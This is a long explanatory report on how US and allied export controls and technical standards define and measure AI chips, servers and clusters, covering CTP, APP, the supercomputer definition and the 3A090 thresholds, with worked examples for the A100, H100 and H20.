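# How regulations and technical standards define AI accelerators, servers and computing clusters

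## AI accelerators, servers, clusters and data centres, and why governments define them

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models much faster than a general-purpose processor. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies that train large AI models use thousands of these chips at once. They mount the chips in servers, network the servers into clusters and house the clusters in data centres.

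Governments began to write rules for this equipment in the early 2020s. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most important chips for AI, and a year later President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large computing clusters. Both measures needed definitions, because exporters and data-centre operators have to know whether a rule covers their equipment. That depends on what counts as one chip or one cluster, and on how to measure its computing power.

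### From chip to campus

NVIDIA's H100 is a good example of an accelerator because analysts often state the size of data centres as a number of H100s. The chip has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon (NVIDIA, 2022). The main server version has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and draws up to 700 watts.

No single feature separates accelerators from other processors. To classify chips that an existing dataset did not cover, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, looked for low-precision arithmetic, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices and high-bandwidth memory, and also required that someone had used the chip to train a notable AI model. That last condition works for retrospective research, but not for an export official who must classify a chip before anyone has trained a model on it.

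A server is a complete computer with its own general-purpose processors and operating system. NVIDIA makes server boards with four or eight H100 accelerators. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the design, any two chips on the eight-chip board can exchange 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, the company's own chip-to-chip connection. PCIe, the ordinary connection inside computers, carries about a seventh of that.

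Racks, the metal frames that hold servers, once did little more than house them, but have since become machines in their own right. The GB200 rack described in NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide holds 18 trays with four GPUs each, and NVLink connects all 72 GPUs. The rack consumes about 120 kilowatts. Based on the switch capacities in the guide, each GPU can send about 7,200 gigabits per second to the others in the rack. Its share of the network that leaves the rack is 400 gigabits per second, one-eighteenth as much. Programmers therefore treat the 72 GPUs almost as one accelerator and try to keep the heaviest traffic within the rack.

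Engineers call such a group a rack-scale system, and Chinese sources call it a supernode. The English name is slightly inaccurate, because these systems can fill more than one rack. NVIDIA offered the 72-GPU group in a version that fills two racks, and designed the same generation of NVLink to connect up to 576 GPUs. Huawei's Atlas 950 starts from a cabinet of 64 accelerators and extends to 8,192, or 128 cabinets, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026). Huawei's own announcement, carried in AAP's *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing* (2026), describes a single scheme of memory addresses across all of them. Anyone who writes a rule about "a computer" has to decide whether such a system is one computer or thousands.

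A cluster is a set of servers networked to work on one task. Data usually travels between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet networks. NVIDIA's basic H100 cluster unit has 32 servers with a total of 256 accelerators. The AI company xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 accelerators in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimated that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it needed 300 megawatts of power.

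Researchers disagree about where a cluster ends. Pilz and colleagues count only machines on one contiguous campus, and they exclude any system with less than 1 per cent of the performance of the leading one at the time. The policy paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Both definitions cover Colossus, but if a company linked two distant sites for one training run, only the second definition could treat them as a single cluster.

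A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses this hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, counts buildings as one AI data centre if they are close together (usually within about 10 kilometres), have the same hardware owner or facility operator, and run specialised AI hardware. The buildings don't have to be networked together. The largest data centre in its current count is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has computing power equal to about 1.475 million H100s and draws 1,246 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest data centre is not necessarily the largest cluster. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators can split a site among many users and jobs.

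### The two meanings of "node"

The word "node" is confusing to anyone who reads rules alongside product manuals. To people who run clusters, a node is one server. Even in this sense, the number of accelerators in a node varies. An H100 node usually has eight, while a GB200 "compute node" is a tray with four, or two in the less dense version. Eighteen nodes can therefore contain 144, 72 or 36 accelerators.

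In chipmaking, a node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres. The number once matched the size of the chip's smallest features. It no longer does, but a smaller number still indicates more advanced manufacturing.

US export law uses the manufacturing sense of "node". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, defines the "16/14 nanometer node" in its *Definitions of Terms*. Measuring a transistor cannot establish whether a chip belongs to that node, so the entry refers the reader to a figure in the 2016 edition of an industry roadmap. Logic chips produced at that node or below are classed as "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", as are chips at any node with non-planar transistors (transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon). Other parts of the rules build on this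 category. The H100, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes on a process named 4N, falls well within it.

Servers are defined mainly in engineering documents, and a law about large installations does not need to define them. Executive Order 14110, for example, used the "computing cluster" as its unit.

### Operations, bit length and sparsity

An operation is one addition or multiplication. Training a model takes a total number of operations, and a chip performs operations at a rate per second. People often confuse the two measures, partly because their abbreviations look alike. "FLOPs" often means a total of floating-point operations (operations on numbers with a movable decimal point), while "FLOPS" means a rate. Executive Order 14110, which the US government revoked in January 2025, used a total of 10^26 operations for a model and a rate of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster.

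The total number of operations a cluster performs is its speed multiplied by its running time. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed on 8-bit numbers would perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A real training run would take longer, since no program keeps every chip at its peak.

The "8-bit" in that sentence is the bit length, or precision, which is the number of bits that the chip uses for each number in a calculation. Eight bits can distinguish only 256 values and sixteen can distinguish 65,536, so shorter numbers are less precise. But on the H100, the 8-bit format takes half the storage of the 16-bit one and runs twice as fast. AI models work surprisingly well with less precise numbers, and NVIDIA built the chip to switch between 8 and 16 bits from one layer of a model to the next.

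There is a second doubling. Many of the numbers inside an AI model are zero, or close enough that a developer can set them to zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. The H100 can skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern. Its dense speed is the peak when it computes every value, and its sparse speed is the peak when it skips some zeros. Technical notes by Lockwood list these theoretical maximums for the main server version, in trillions of operations per second:

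| Bit length | Dense | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 66.9 | not listed |
| 16 | 989.4 | 1,978.9 |
| 8 | 1,978.9 | 3,957.8 |

The maker's own figures agree once adjusted for a footnote. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits on its product page, both marked with an asterisk. NVIDIA (2024) explained in a data sheet with earlier, rounded numbers that the marked speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it.

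The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second both at 8 bits dense and at 16 bits sparse, so a threshold that does not specify precision and sparsity leaves room for dispute over which is meant. The chip's dense 16-bit and sparse 8-bit speeds differ by a factor of about four. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus at 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second, counting dense 16-bit arithmetic, but the same chips reach about 7.9 × 10^20 at 8 bits with sparsity.

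In the table, halving the bit length from 16 to 8 doubles the dense speed, so speed times bit length stays the same. Total processing performance, the US export-control score for a chip, is based on that product. The pattern does not hold at 64 bits, the precision used in an older US measure for whole computers. At 64 bits, the H100 runs at about a thirtieth of its dense 8-bit speed.

Versions of a chip that share a name can also differ in speed. The H100 NVL, which fits standard expansion slots, is about 16 per cent slower at 8 bits than the main server version of the H100. Lockwood describes the H200, by contrast, as an H100 with more and faster memory, so a measure based on operations per second alone cannot distinguish the two, even though faster memory is the only reason to buy the H200.

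### Why regulators start from hardware

Datasets, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because anyone can copy them easily and nobody can get the copies back. A chip is a physical object, and while one user occupies it, another cannot. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the fullest case for therefore regulating AI through hardware, an argument that rests on four properties.

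Large installations are detectable because they need industrial buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. In the paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, with each eight-chip server drawing 10.2 kilowatts, consumes more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Hardware is excludable because whoever holds the chips can refuse access to them. It is quantifiable because one can count chips and look up their speeds. Few firms make it. When the paper appeared, NVIDIA had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depended on.

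Control over hardware matters because, according to the paper, models have gained abilities fairly reliably as developers used more computing power to train them. The computing power used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

The case has weaknesses, several of which the paper acknowledges. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some dangerous narrow models may never need much. Consumer graphics chips, which the export rules mostly do not restrict, keep getting faster. Satellite images can reveal large data centres, but most of these hold ordinary servers, and the images do not show what the machines inside are doing.

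Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts the general argument but finds that governance in the United States, the European Union and Britain has relied on figures that companies report about themselves, and that no government has an independent technical means of checking them. That seems right, and it limits what "quantifiable" can mean. Counting chips when they are sold is fairly easy, but establishing how many operations a customer later performed on them is much harder, and a precise definition does not make it easier.

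### Three uses, and three degrees of legal force

Export licensing is the most consequential use of a hardware definition. An exporter must be able to classify a product before it ships, so the definition has to rest on properties fixed at the factory, such as peak speed or manufacturing node. The buyer's intended use can affect whether a licence is needed, but it is a poor basis for defining the chip.

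Reporting duties for clusters need a definition that accounts for how the servers are connected. An operator creates a cluster by connecting servers, and the same servers on a slower network might fall outside the definition. The rules must also specify who reports, because the owner and the user are often different companies. For example, according to Epoch AI's records, Amazon owns the New Carlisle data centre and Anthropic uses it.

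The remaining use of definitions is commercial. To compare products, buyers need common terms and test conditions more than they need a threshold. A definition written for one of these purposes can serve another badly. For example, peak speed is convenient for a licensing officer, but a buyer cares more about how fast the machine runs a real model.

Definitions also differ in legal force. A binding rule, such as the US Export Administration Regulations, imposes a duty and lets a government punish those who ignore it. A control list sets out the items to which such a rule applies, and the US list is part of the regulations. In 3A090, the list's entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Category 4 is computers, so 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on its destination and recipient as well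 as the listing, so a listing is not in itself a ban.

A voluntary standard is not legally binding by itself. Chinese national standards with the prefix GB/T, for example, are recommendations that manufacturers may ignore unless a contract or law makes them compulsory. But a government can give a technical document legal force by citing it. BIS did this with the industry roadmap behind its "16/14 nanometer node". Engineers drew the roadmap's figure to describe their industry's plans, and it now helps determine which chips fall under US export controls. Because BIS cited the 2016 edition, later editions do not change the legal definition.

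## How export controls measured computers before AI chips

The United States and its allies restricted exports of supercomputers for decades before they restricted AI chips. They feared that rivals would use the machines to design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that these exports were simple to control before the 1990s, because only a few supercomputers existed and American companies had made almost all of them.

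As computers spread and grew more varied, officials needed a formula that could rank any machine. From the early 1990s the US government used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). In 2006 Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) replaced CTP for computers.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

CTP rates a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced CTP but printed the full method in the same rule, because a few entries for chips still relied on it. The calculation starts from the "computing element", typically a single arithmetic unit, and has three steps.

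First, the exporter works out how many operations per second each element can perform at every number length it supports. The second step multiplies each rate by an adjustment for length:

L = 1/3 + (length in bits)/96

A 64-bit operation therefore counts as 1, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and an 8-bit operation as five-twelfths. Each element keeps its best result.

The last step adds the elements together, counting the fastest in full and the others at a reduced weight. If the elements share memory, each one after the fastest counts at 0.75 of its value, so four equal elements score 3.25 times as much as one. If they don't share memory, the weight falls as elements are added, from 0.75 up to the 32nd element to 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. Most elements count for even less if their data channels carry less than 20 megabytes per second. With fast enough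 channels, a thousand equal elements score about 353 times as much as one.

### How ordinary computers overtook the thresholds

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In 2002 the threshold for China was 190,000 MTOPS. The limits varied by country from 1996, and the later rows of this table apply to "Tier 3", a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table is drawn from the history by McLoughlin and Fergusson.

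| Year announced or adopted | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers (2,000 for military buyers) |
| 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
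| 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

Commodity hardware drove these increases. Intel's Itanium processor reportedly prompted the last one. A single chip scored 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them scored 190,000, exactly the new limit. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits a good desktop would have needed a licence for export to China.

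The thresholds followed the market much more closely than military need. Studies from Stanford University in the 1990s had matched military tasks to the performance of the computers that supported them. They put the simulation of nuclear blasts at roughly 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS and three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons at 46,000 to 76,000. By 2002 the limit was well above both ranges. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, criticised officials for justifying the increases by the computers already on sale, without identifying the security interests at stake at each level.

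Buyers could also build a fast machine by clustering slower ones. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this with lower-end computers. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded more generally that clustering undermined the controls, even if governments could still control large stand-alone machines. Regulators could calculate a cluster's CTP, but a licensing officer saw only the shipment, and each computer in it might be under the limit.

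CTP still had defenders, who thought an imperfect common measure was better than none. It was also protected by a defence act for fiscal year 1998, which required the president to report to Congress, and then wait, before raising the CTP level at which exporters had to notify the government of sales to Tier 3. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls on high-performance computers, since no meaningful standard for them existed, but he kept them because the act required it. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal. This episode is a good argument for keeping technical measures out of statutes, because they go out of date quickly.

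### The alternatives to a speed score

By 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security had two main technical objections to CTP. The formula gave credit for operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then perform very quickly for sound and video. This overstated their capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. CTP also did not distinguish clusters of commodity chips from vector supercomputers, in which one instruction processes a row of numbers. The government considered the vector machines much more important for national security.

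Officials had been collecting alternatives to CTP since 1999. The simplest was to count processors instead of using a formula. Others were more rigorous formulas that would include memory speed, the speed of the connections between processors, or both. According to the bureau, every option either raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

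The case against counting processors is strong. The General Accounting Office found no agreement among researchers or companies on how to define a processor. It also expected a count to need exceptions for unusually fast single processors and for computers of unusual design, and doubted that the result would be more accurate than MTOPS.

The same auditors had criticised MTOPS for leaving out memory retrieval times and connections between processors, both of which affect how fast a machine runs. The government nevertheless chose a formula that exporters could calculate from published specifications, and accepted that it would miss such differences. A score based on arithmetic alone still misses them, so it treats the H100 and the H200 alike despite their different memory bandwidth.

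Some critics thought any new speed measure would have the same flaw as the old one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in 2001 that no single parameter could adequately measure a system and that the United States should drop its controls on computer hardware altogether.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The new formula came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) and apply the lists through their own laws. The group, which then had 40 members, adopted APP in December 2005, and the United States put it into force in April 2006.

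APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter takes the peak number of these operations per clock cycle and multiplies it by the number of cycles per second. This gives the processor's rate, R. The exporter then multiplies each rate by a weight, W, and adds the results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The total is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. A chip counts as a vector processor if it has built-in instructions for calculating on rows of 64-bit numbers, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers that hold 64 numbers each. The Bureau of Industry and Security based the weights on benchmark results and an analysis of applications, and called 0.3 "a rough approximation" of how other machines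 performed relative to vector ones.

The bureau's own example was a projected Itanium processor with two cores running at 4 gigahertz, which would score 0.0384 WT. Working backwards, that implies 32 operations per cycle:

32 operations × 4 billion cycles per second = 0.128 trillion operations per second

0.128 × 0.3 = 0.0384 WT

The 2006 threshold for a complete computer was 0.75 WT. A shared-memory machine with 19 of these processors would have scored 0.73 WT and not been controlled, while one with 20 would have scored 0.77 WT and needed a licence for some destinations. Seven vector processors, each with the same peak speed, would have been enough to exceed the threshold.

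The sum depends on which processors belong to the same computer. The 2006 rule required exporters to add up processors that worked simultaneously and shared memory, or that were joined by specially designed hardware. It excluded processors connected by a local area network or by any link implemented by software. A thousand of the projected Itaniums would have totalled 38.4 WT, about 51 times the threshold, if they counted as one computer, but exporters would have scored each server separately if an ordinary local network connected them.

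The bureau did this deliberately. It pointed out that Chinese clusters of commodity machines already appeared on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers, and it set the threshold to cover the proprietary systems that the United States could still control. It expected applications to export high-performance computers to fall by about 90 per cent, which meant only six fewer applications over six months.

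### Where Adjusted Peak Performance still applies

APP remains in the computer entry of the Wassenaar list and of the national lists modelled on it. The US entry is 4A003, and BIS regulations still defined APP in August 2026. Hong Kong uses the same entry number and nearly the same wording. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers*, last revised in July 2025, controls digital computers above 70 WT, and software and technology for developing or producing computers above 24 WT. The equivalent limits in 2006 were 0.75 and 0.04 WT. Regulators have had to raise APP limits, as they did CTP limits, but more slowly. The limit for computers has risen about 93-fold since 2006.

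Countries update their lists at different times, so an exporter has to check the figure in the list that applies. According to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), Wassenaar published a revised list on 5 December 2025. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) puts Wassenaar's controls into European Union law. A newer version took effect on 20 November 2026, and the main additions summarized in AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) include none to the category for computers. Britain planned to adopt Wassenaar's 2025 changes on 1 December 2026, according to the official notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

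The Hong Kong text also changes the rule for adding processors together: they must now share memory, whereas specially designed hardware used to be enough. Processors share memory if every processor can reach every memory location in the system through hardware, without help from software. A rack-scale system with a single scheme of memory addresses could therefore count as one very large computer, even if it fills many cabinets, while a conventional cluster of separate servers would usually count as many small ones. Exporters must also add up all processors and accelerators that work simultaneously on the same die.

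### Why a 64-bit score misjudges AI chips

APP suited its original purpose well because simulations of explosions or airflow generally need 64-bit numbers, and a processor that is fast only on shorter numbers is of little use for them. AI models work well with shorter numbers, so for AI, a processor's speed on those matters more than its speed on 64-bit numbers.

An H100 performs up to 66.9 trillion operations per second at 64 bits. Its APP is therefore about 20 WT, or 60 WT if it qualifies as a vector processor, so a single chip is below the 70 WT limit either way. Four chips that share memory would exceed the limit even at the lower weight. But APP cannot rank chips by their value for AI. The H100 is thirty times as fast at 8 bits as at 64, yet a chip with the same 64-bit speed and no faster 8-bit mode would have the same APP.

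The formula works even worse for chips without 64-bit arithmetic. It gives them a rate of zero, so a computer with 10,000 of them would have an APP of zero, however fast it was at 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. A designer could lower a chip's APP and make it better for AI by replacing its 64-bit circuits with 4-bit ones.

CTP would have worked better for identifying AI chips in 2022, because it gave partial credit for operations on short numbers, the same feature that had made it misleading for scientific computers in 2006. With CTP's length adjustment alone, an H100 would score about 12 times as high on its 8-bit arithmetic as on its 64-bit arithmetic. Total processing performance, the US score for AI chips, also counts operations on short numbers, but weights them in strict proportion to their bit length.

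### The 2022 definition of a supercomputer

In 2022 the United States also added a definition of "supercomputer" to Part 772 of its export regulations. The definition applies in the rules on foreign-made products and on how buyers intend to use goods. A licensing officer can therefore use it to judge the installation a buyer is assembling, as well as the item being exported.

As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule published in November, amends Part 772, which contains the definition, so the wording may have changed since August.

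The volume, about 1,178 cubic metres, equals that of 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet each. Reaching 100 petaflops at 64 bits takes 1,495 H100s, or 187 servers of eight. Even with one server per rack, the racks would fill less than half of the permitted volume.

This definition has no weights for vector processors, and it covers systems with shared memory, distributed memory or both. A networked cluster that would count as hundreds of separate computers under APP can therefore be a single supercomputer. But the definition does not count arithmetic below 32 bits, so it too would not cover a machine built entirely from chips that work only with shorter numbers.

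The supercomputer definition is also unclear about machines in several halls. A note allows the volume to include empty floor space between racks and adjacent floors of a multi-floor system, but it does not mention separate halls or buildings. BIS defines a "system" as any combination of items that operate together to perform a function, which could easily include two linked halls. However, the capacity must fit within 41,600 cubic feet, and a box drawn around two distant halls would normally be larger than that. If an operator put 900 H100s in each of two distant halls and ran them as one cluster, the cluster would have about 120 petaflops at 64 bits, but each hall would have only 60. On a plain reading, neither the halls nor the cluster would be a supercomputer. This would not help the operator of a much larger cluster, who would have to keep fewer than 1,495 H100s in every 41,600 cubic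 feet.

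## How US export rules measure an AI accelerator

The US control-list entry for AI chips, 3A090, counts arithmetic at every bit length, unlike the supercomputer definition, which excludes arithmetic below 32 bits. Of the entry's three paragraphs, 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, 3A090.b covers weaker ones that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to most accelerators.

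The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) set the thresholds for processors in a rule issued in October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the whole entry with later notes. In November 2026, BIS changed the countries and conditions attached to the entry, but its summary of that rule mentions no change to the thresholds.

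The entry applies to GPUs, TPUs, vision processors, programmable chips and custom-built circuits, among others, so the maker's name for a product matters little. Any chip with at least one digital processing unit gets a score called total processing performance (TPP).

### Total processing performance

The exporter calculates a score for each processing unit on the chip and adds the scores together:

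TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of this step, as does most of an AI model's computation.

The factor of 2 is included because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Twice the MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the data sheet, so an exporter can multiply the data-sheet speed by the bit length. Doubling the data-sheet speed again would be a mistake.

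The bit length in the formula is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The chip often adds the product to a running total that has more bits, but the total's length doesn't count. For a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps a 32-bit total, the bit length is 16.

In BIS's example, a chip reaches the main threshold, a TPP of 4,800, with 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. The formula treats integer and floating-point operations alike, although developers train models mostly with floating-point arithmetic.

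Many chips work at several bit lengths, and the rules use the highest TPP among them. Otherwise, an exporter could bring the H100 below the main threshold by choosing 64 bits. At that length the chip performs 66.9 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,282, compared with more than 15,800 at 8 or 16 bits.

If a chip has both a dense and a sparse speed, the dense one counts. NVIDIA advertises sparse speeds for the H100, so exporters have to halve them before they calculate its TPP. BIS didn't explain this choice in the technical note, but a good argument for it is that a developer gets the sparse speed only if the zeros in a model fall in the right pattern.

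The speed in the formula is a theoretical maximum. BIS assumes it to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in "annual or brochure" (presumably a misprint for "a manual or brochure"). Exporters therefore don't have to test anything, but the score is only as reliable as the manufacturer's documents.

### Performance density

A threshold based on TPP alone has an obvious weakness. A buyer who can't get one large chip can order several small ones. In 2023 BIS added a second measure to prevent this:

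Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable die area is the total area of all logic dies in the package that are made on a process with non-planar transistors. Memory dies and logic dies with planar transistors don't count, so a designer can't lower the performance density by adding a large, cheap die of either kind. A chip with only planar transistors has no applicable die area, so on a plain reading only a threshold based on TPP alone can cover it.

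If a designer divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,958, below 4,800. Each would also have a quarter of the die area, so its density would be the same as the H100's, about 19.4. All four would still be controlled, because 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

The density measure does not fully prevent buyers from using more and smaller chips instead, although the Bureau of Industry and Security says it "prevents the workaround". Density is irrelevant below a TPP of 1,600, and a chip with a tenth of an H100's TPP would score 1,583. Ten such chips would match the H100's total TPP without any of them falling under 3A090.

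A designer can also stay outside the entry by using silicon inefficiently. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 is outside it if its density is below 3.2, which requires a die of about 750 square millimetres. A buyer would need seven of these chips to match an H100, with more than six times as much silicon. Both substitutes also need extra boards, power and networking, and they lose time whenever one chip waits for data from another. Substitution remains possible, but the density measure makes it expensive, which may be enough for BIS's purposes.

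### The thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b

A chip designed or marketed for data centres falls under the entry if it meets any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

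Densities are hard to picture, but they translate into die areas. This table gives the approximate areas, in square millimetres, that put a data-centre chip in each paragraph:

| TPP | 3A090.a | 3A090.b | Outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | Up to 270 | 270 to 500 | Over 500 |
| 2,000 | Up to 338 | 338 to 625 | Over 625 |
| 2,400 | Up to 405 | 405 to 1,500 | Over 1,500 |
| 4,000 | Up to 676 | 676 to 2,500 | Over 2,500 |

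The die area a chip needs to avoid the controls doubles at a score of 2,400. Just below that score, 750 square millimetres is enough, which is large but ordinary for an AI accelerator. At 2,400, the chip needs 1,500 square millimetres. Standard lithography machines can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at once, so a manufacturer would normally have to combine at least two dies. This makes 2,400 close to an absolute limit for makers of single-die chips.

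The paragraphs also overlap slightly, because 3A090.b.2 has no upper limit on TPP. A chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a density of 4 meets both 3A090.a.1 and 3A090.b.2. The entry has no rule for choosing between them, and an exporter would be unwise to rely on the more lenient paragraph.

Data-centre chips in 3A090.b can qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, but those in 3A090.a can't. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter using the exception for China must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to decide whether the exporter may use it. The exception doesn't cover military buyers.

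The list of countries that require an export licence has changed more than the thresholds. The 2025 text required a licence worldwide for 3A090.a items, in line with the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule restored the earlier requirements for three country groups, including one that contains China. It also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

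### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

3A090.a and 3A090.b do not cover a chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, 3A090.a covers it, but it can qualify for the notification exception.

Two graphics cards could therefore use the same die and have the same TPP of 4,700, but only the one sold for servers would be controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this condition so that the lower thresholds would not cover more consumer chips as those chips improved.

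The condition that a chip be designed or marketed for data centres is less objective than the rest of the entry. Examining a chip doesn't show how its maker markets it, and a buyer can put a games card in a server. Because either design or marketing is enough, a maker that designed a chip for data centres can't avoid the condition by advertising it to gamers. But the design can also be ambiguous, since the same die may go into both gaming and data-centre products.

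### Three worked examples

The A100 is the NVIDIA accelerator that preceded the H100. NVIDIA rates it at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulate computations.

2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's 8-bit speed of 624 trillion operations per second gives the same result. The chip therefore exceeds the main threshold by 4 per cent and falls under 3A090.a.1. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04, which also puts the chip under 3A090.a.2.

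For the H100, NVIDIA's dense 8-bit speed is about 1,979 trillion operations per second.

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

The H100 has more than three times the TPP and density that 3A090.a requires. The slower H100 NVL has a TPP of about 13,300, also far above the threshold.

The H20 is a slower variant of the H100 that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under the 2023 thresholds. It performs 296 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits.

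296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20's result is 32 points below the 2,400 needed for 3A090.b.1. It exceeds the 1,600 needed for 3A090.b.2, but that paragraph also requires a density of at least 3.2. The H20 is generally understood to use the same die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic switched off. If so, its density is 2.91 and it falls outside both paragraphs. The die would have to be 740 square millimetres or smaller for the density to reach 3.2.

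| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | Outside 3A090 |

The H20 would fall under 3A090.b if the rule counted sparsity, assuming its sparse speed is twice its dense speed, as on the H100. Its TPP would rise to 4,736 and its performance density to 5.82.

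A chip outside 3A090 may still be on the control list. The 2023 text of another entry, 3A991.p, covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, a figure that is not multiplied by bit length. The H20 performs 37 times that many. The controls on 3A991 are much lighter than those on 3A090 and exist for anti-terrorism reasons.

### High-bandwidth memory

3A090.c uses a different measure because it covers memory, which does almost no arithmetic. The exporter divides the memory's bandwidth in gigabytes per second by the area of the package or stack in square millimetres, and the memory is controlled if the result is above 2. For example, a stack of 110 square millimetres that carries 800 gigabytes per second has a density of about 7.3. A stack of that size would fall outside 3A090.c only if it carried 220 gigabytes per second or less.

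The definition covers any dynamic random-access memory above the threshold, even if it doesn't follow the industry's standards for high-bandwidth memory, so a manufacturer can't avoid the controls by departing from those standards. Under the 2025 text, exporters need a licence to send this memory to Macau or to countries in Group D:5.

Memory already in the same package as a processor, such as the H100's, doesn't need a separate classification if the package's main function is processing. This avoids controlling the same product twice, but it also means a chip's memory speed doesn't affect whether the chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

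### Chips with no trusted score

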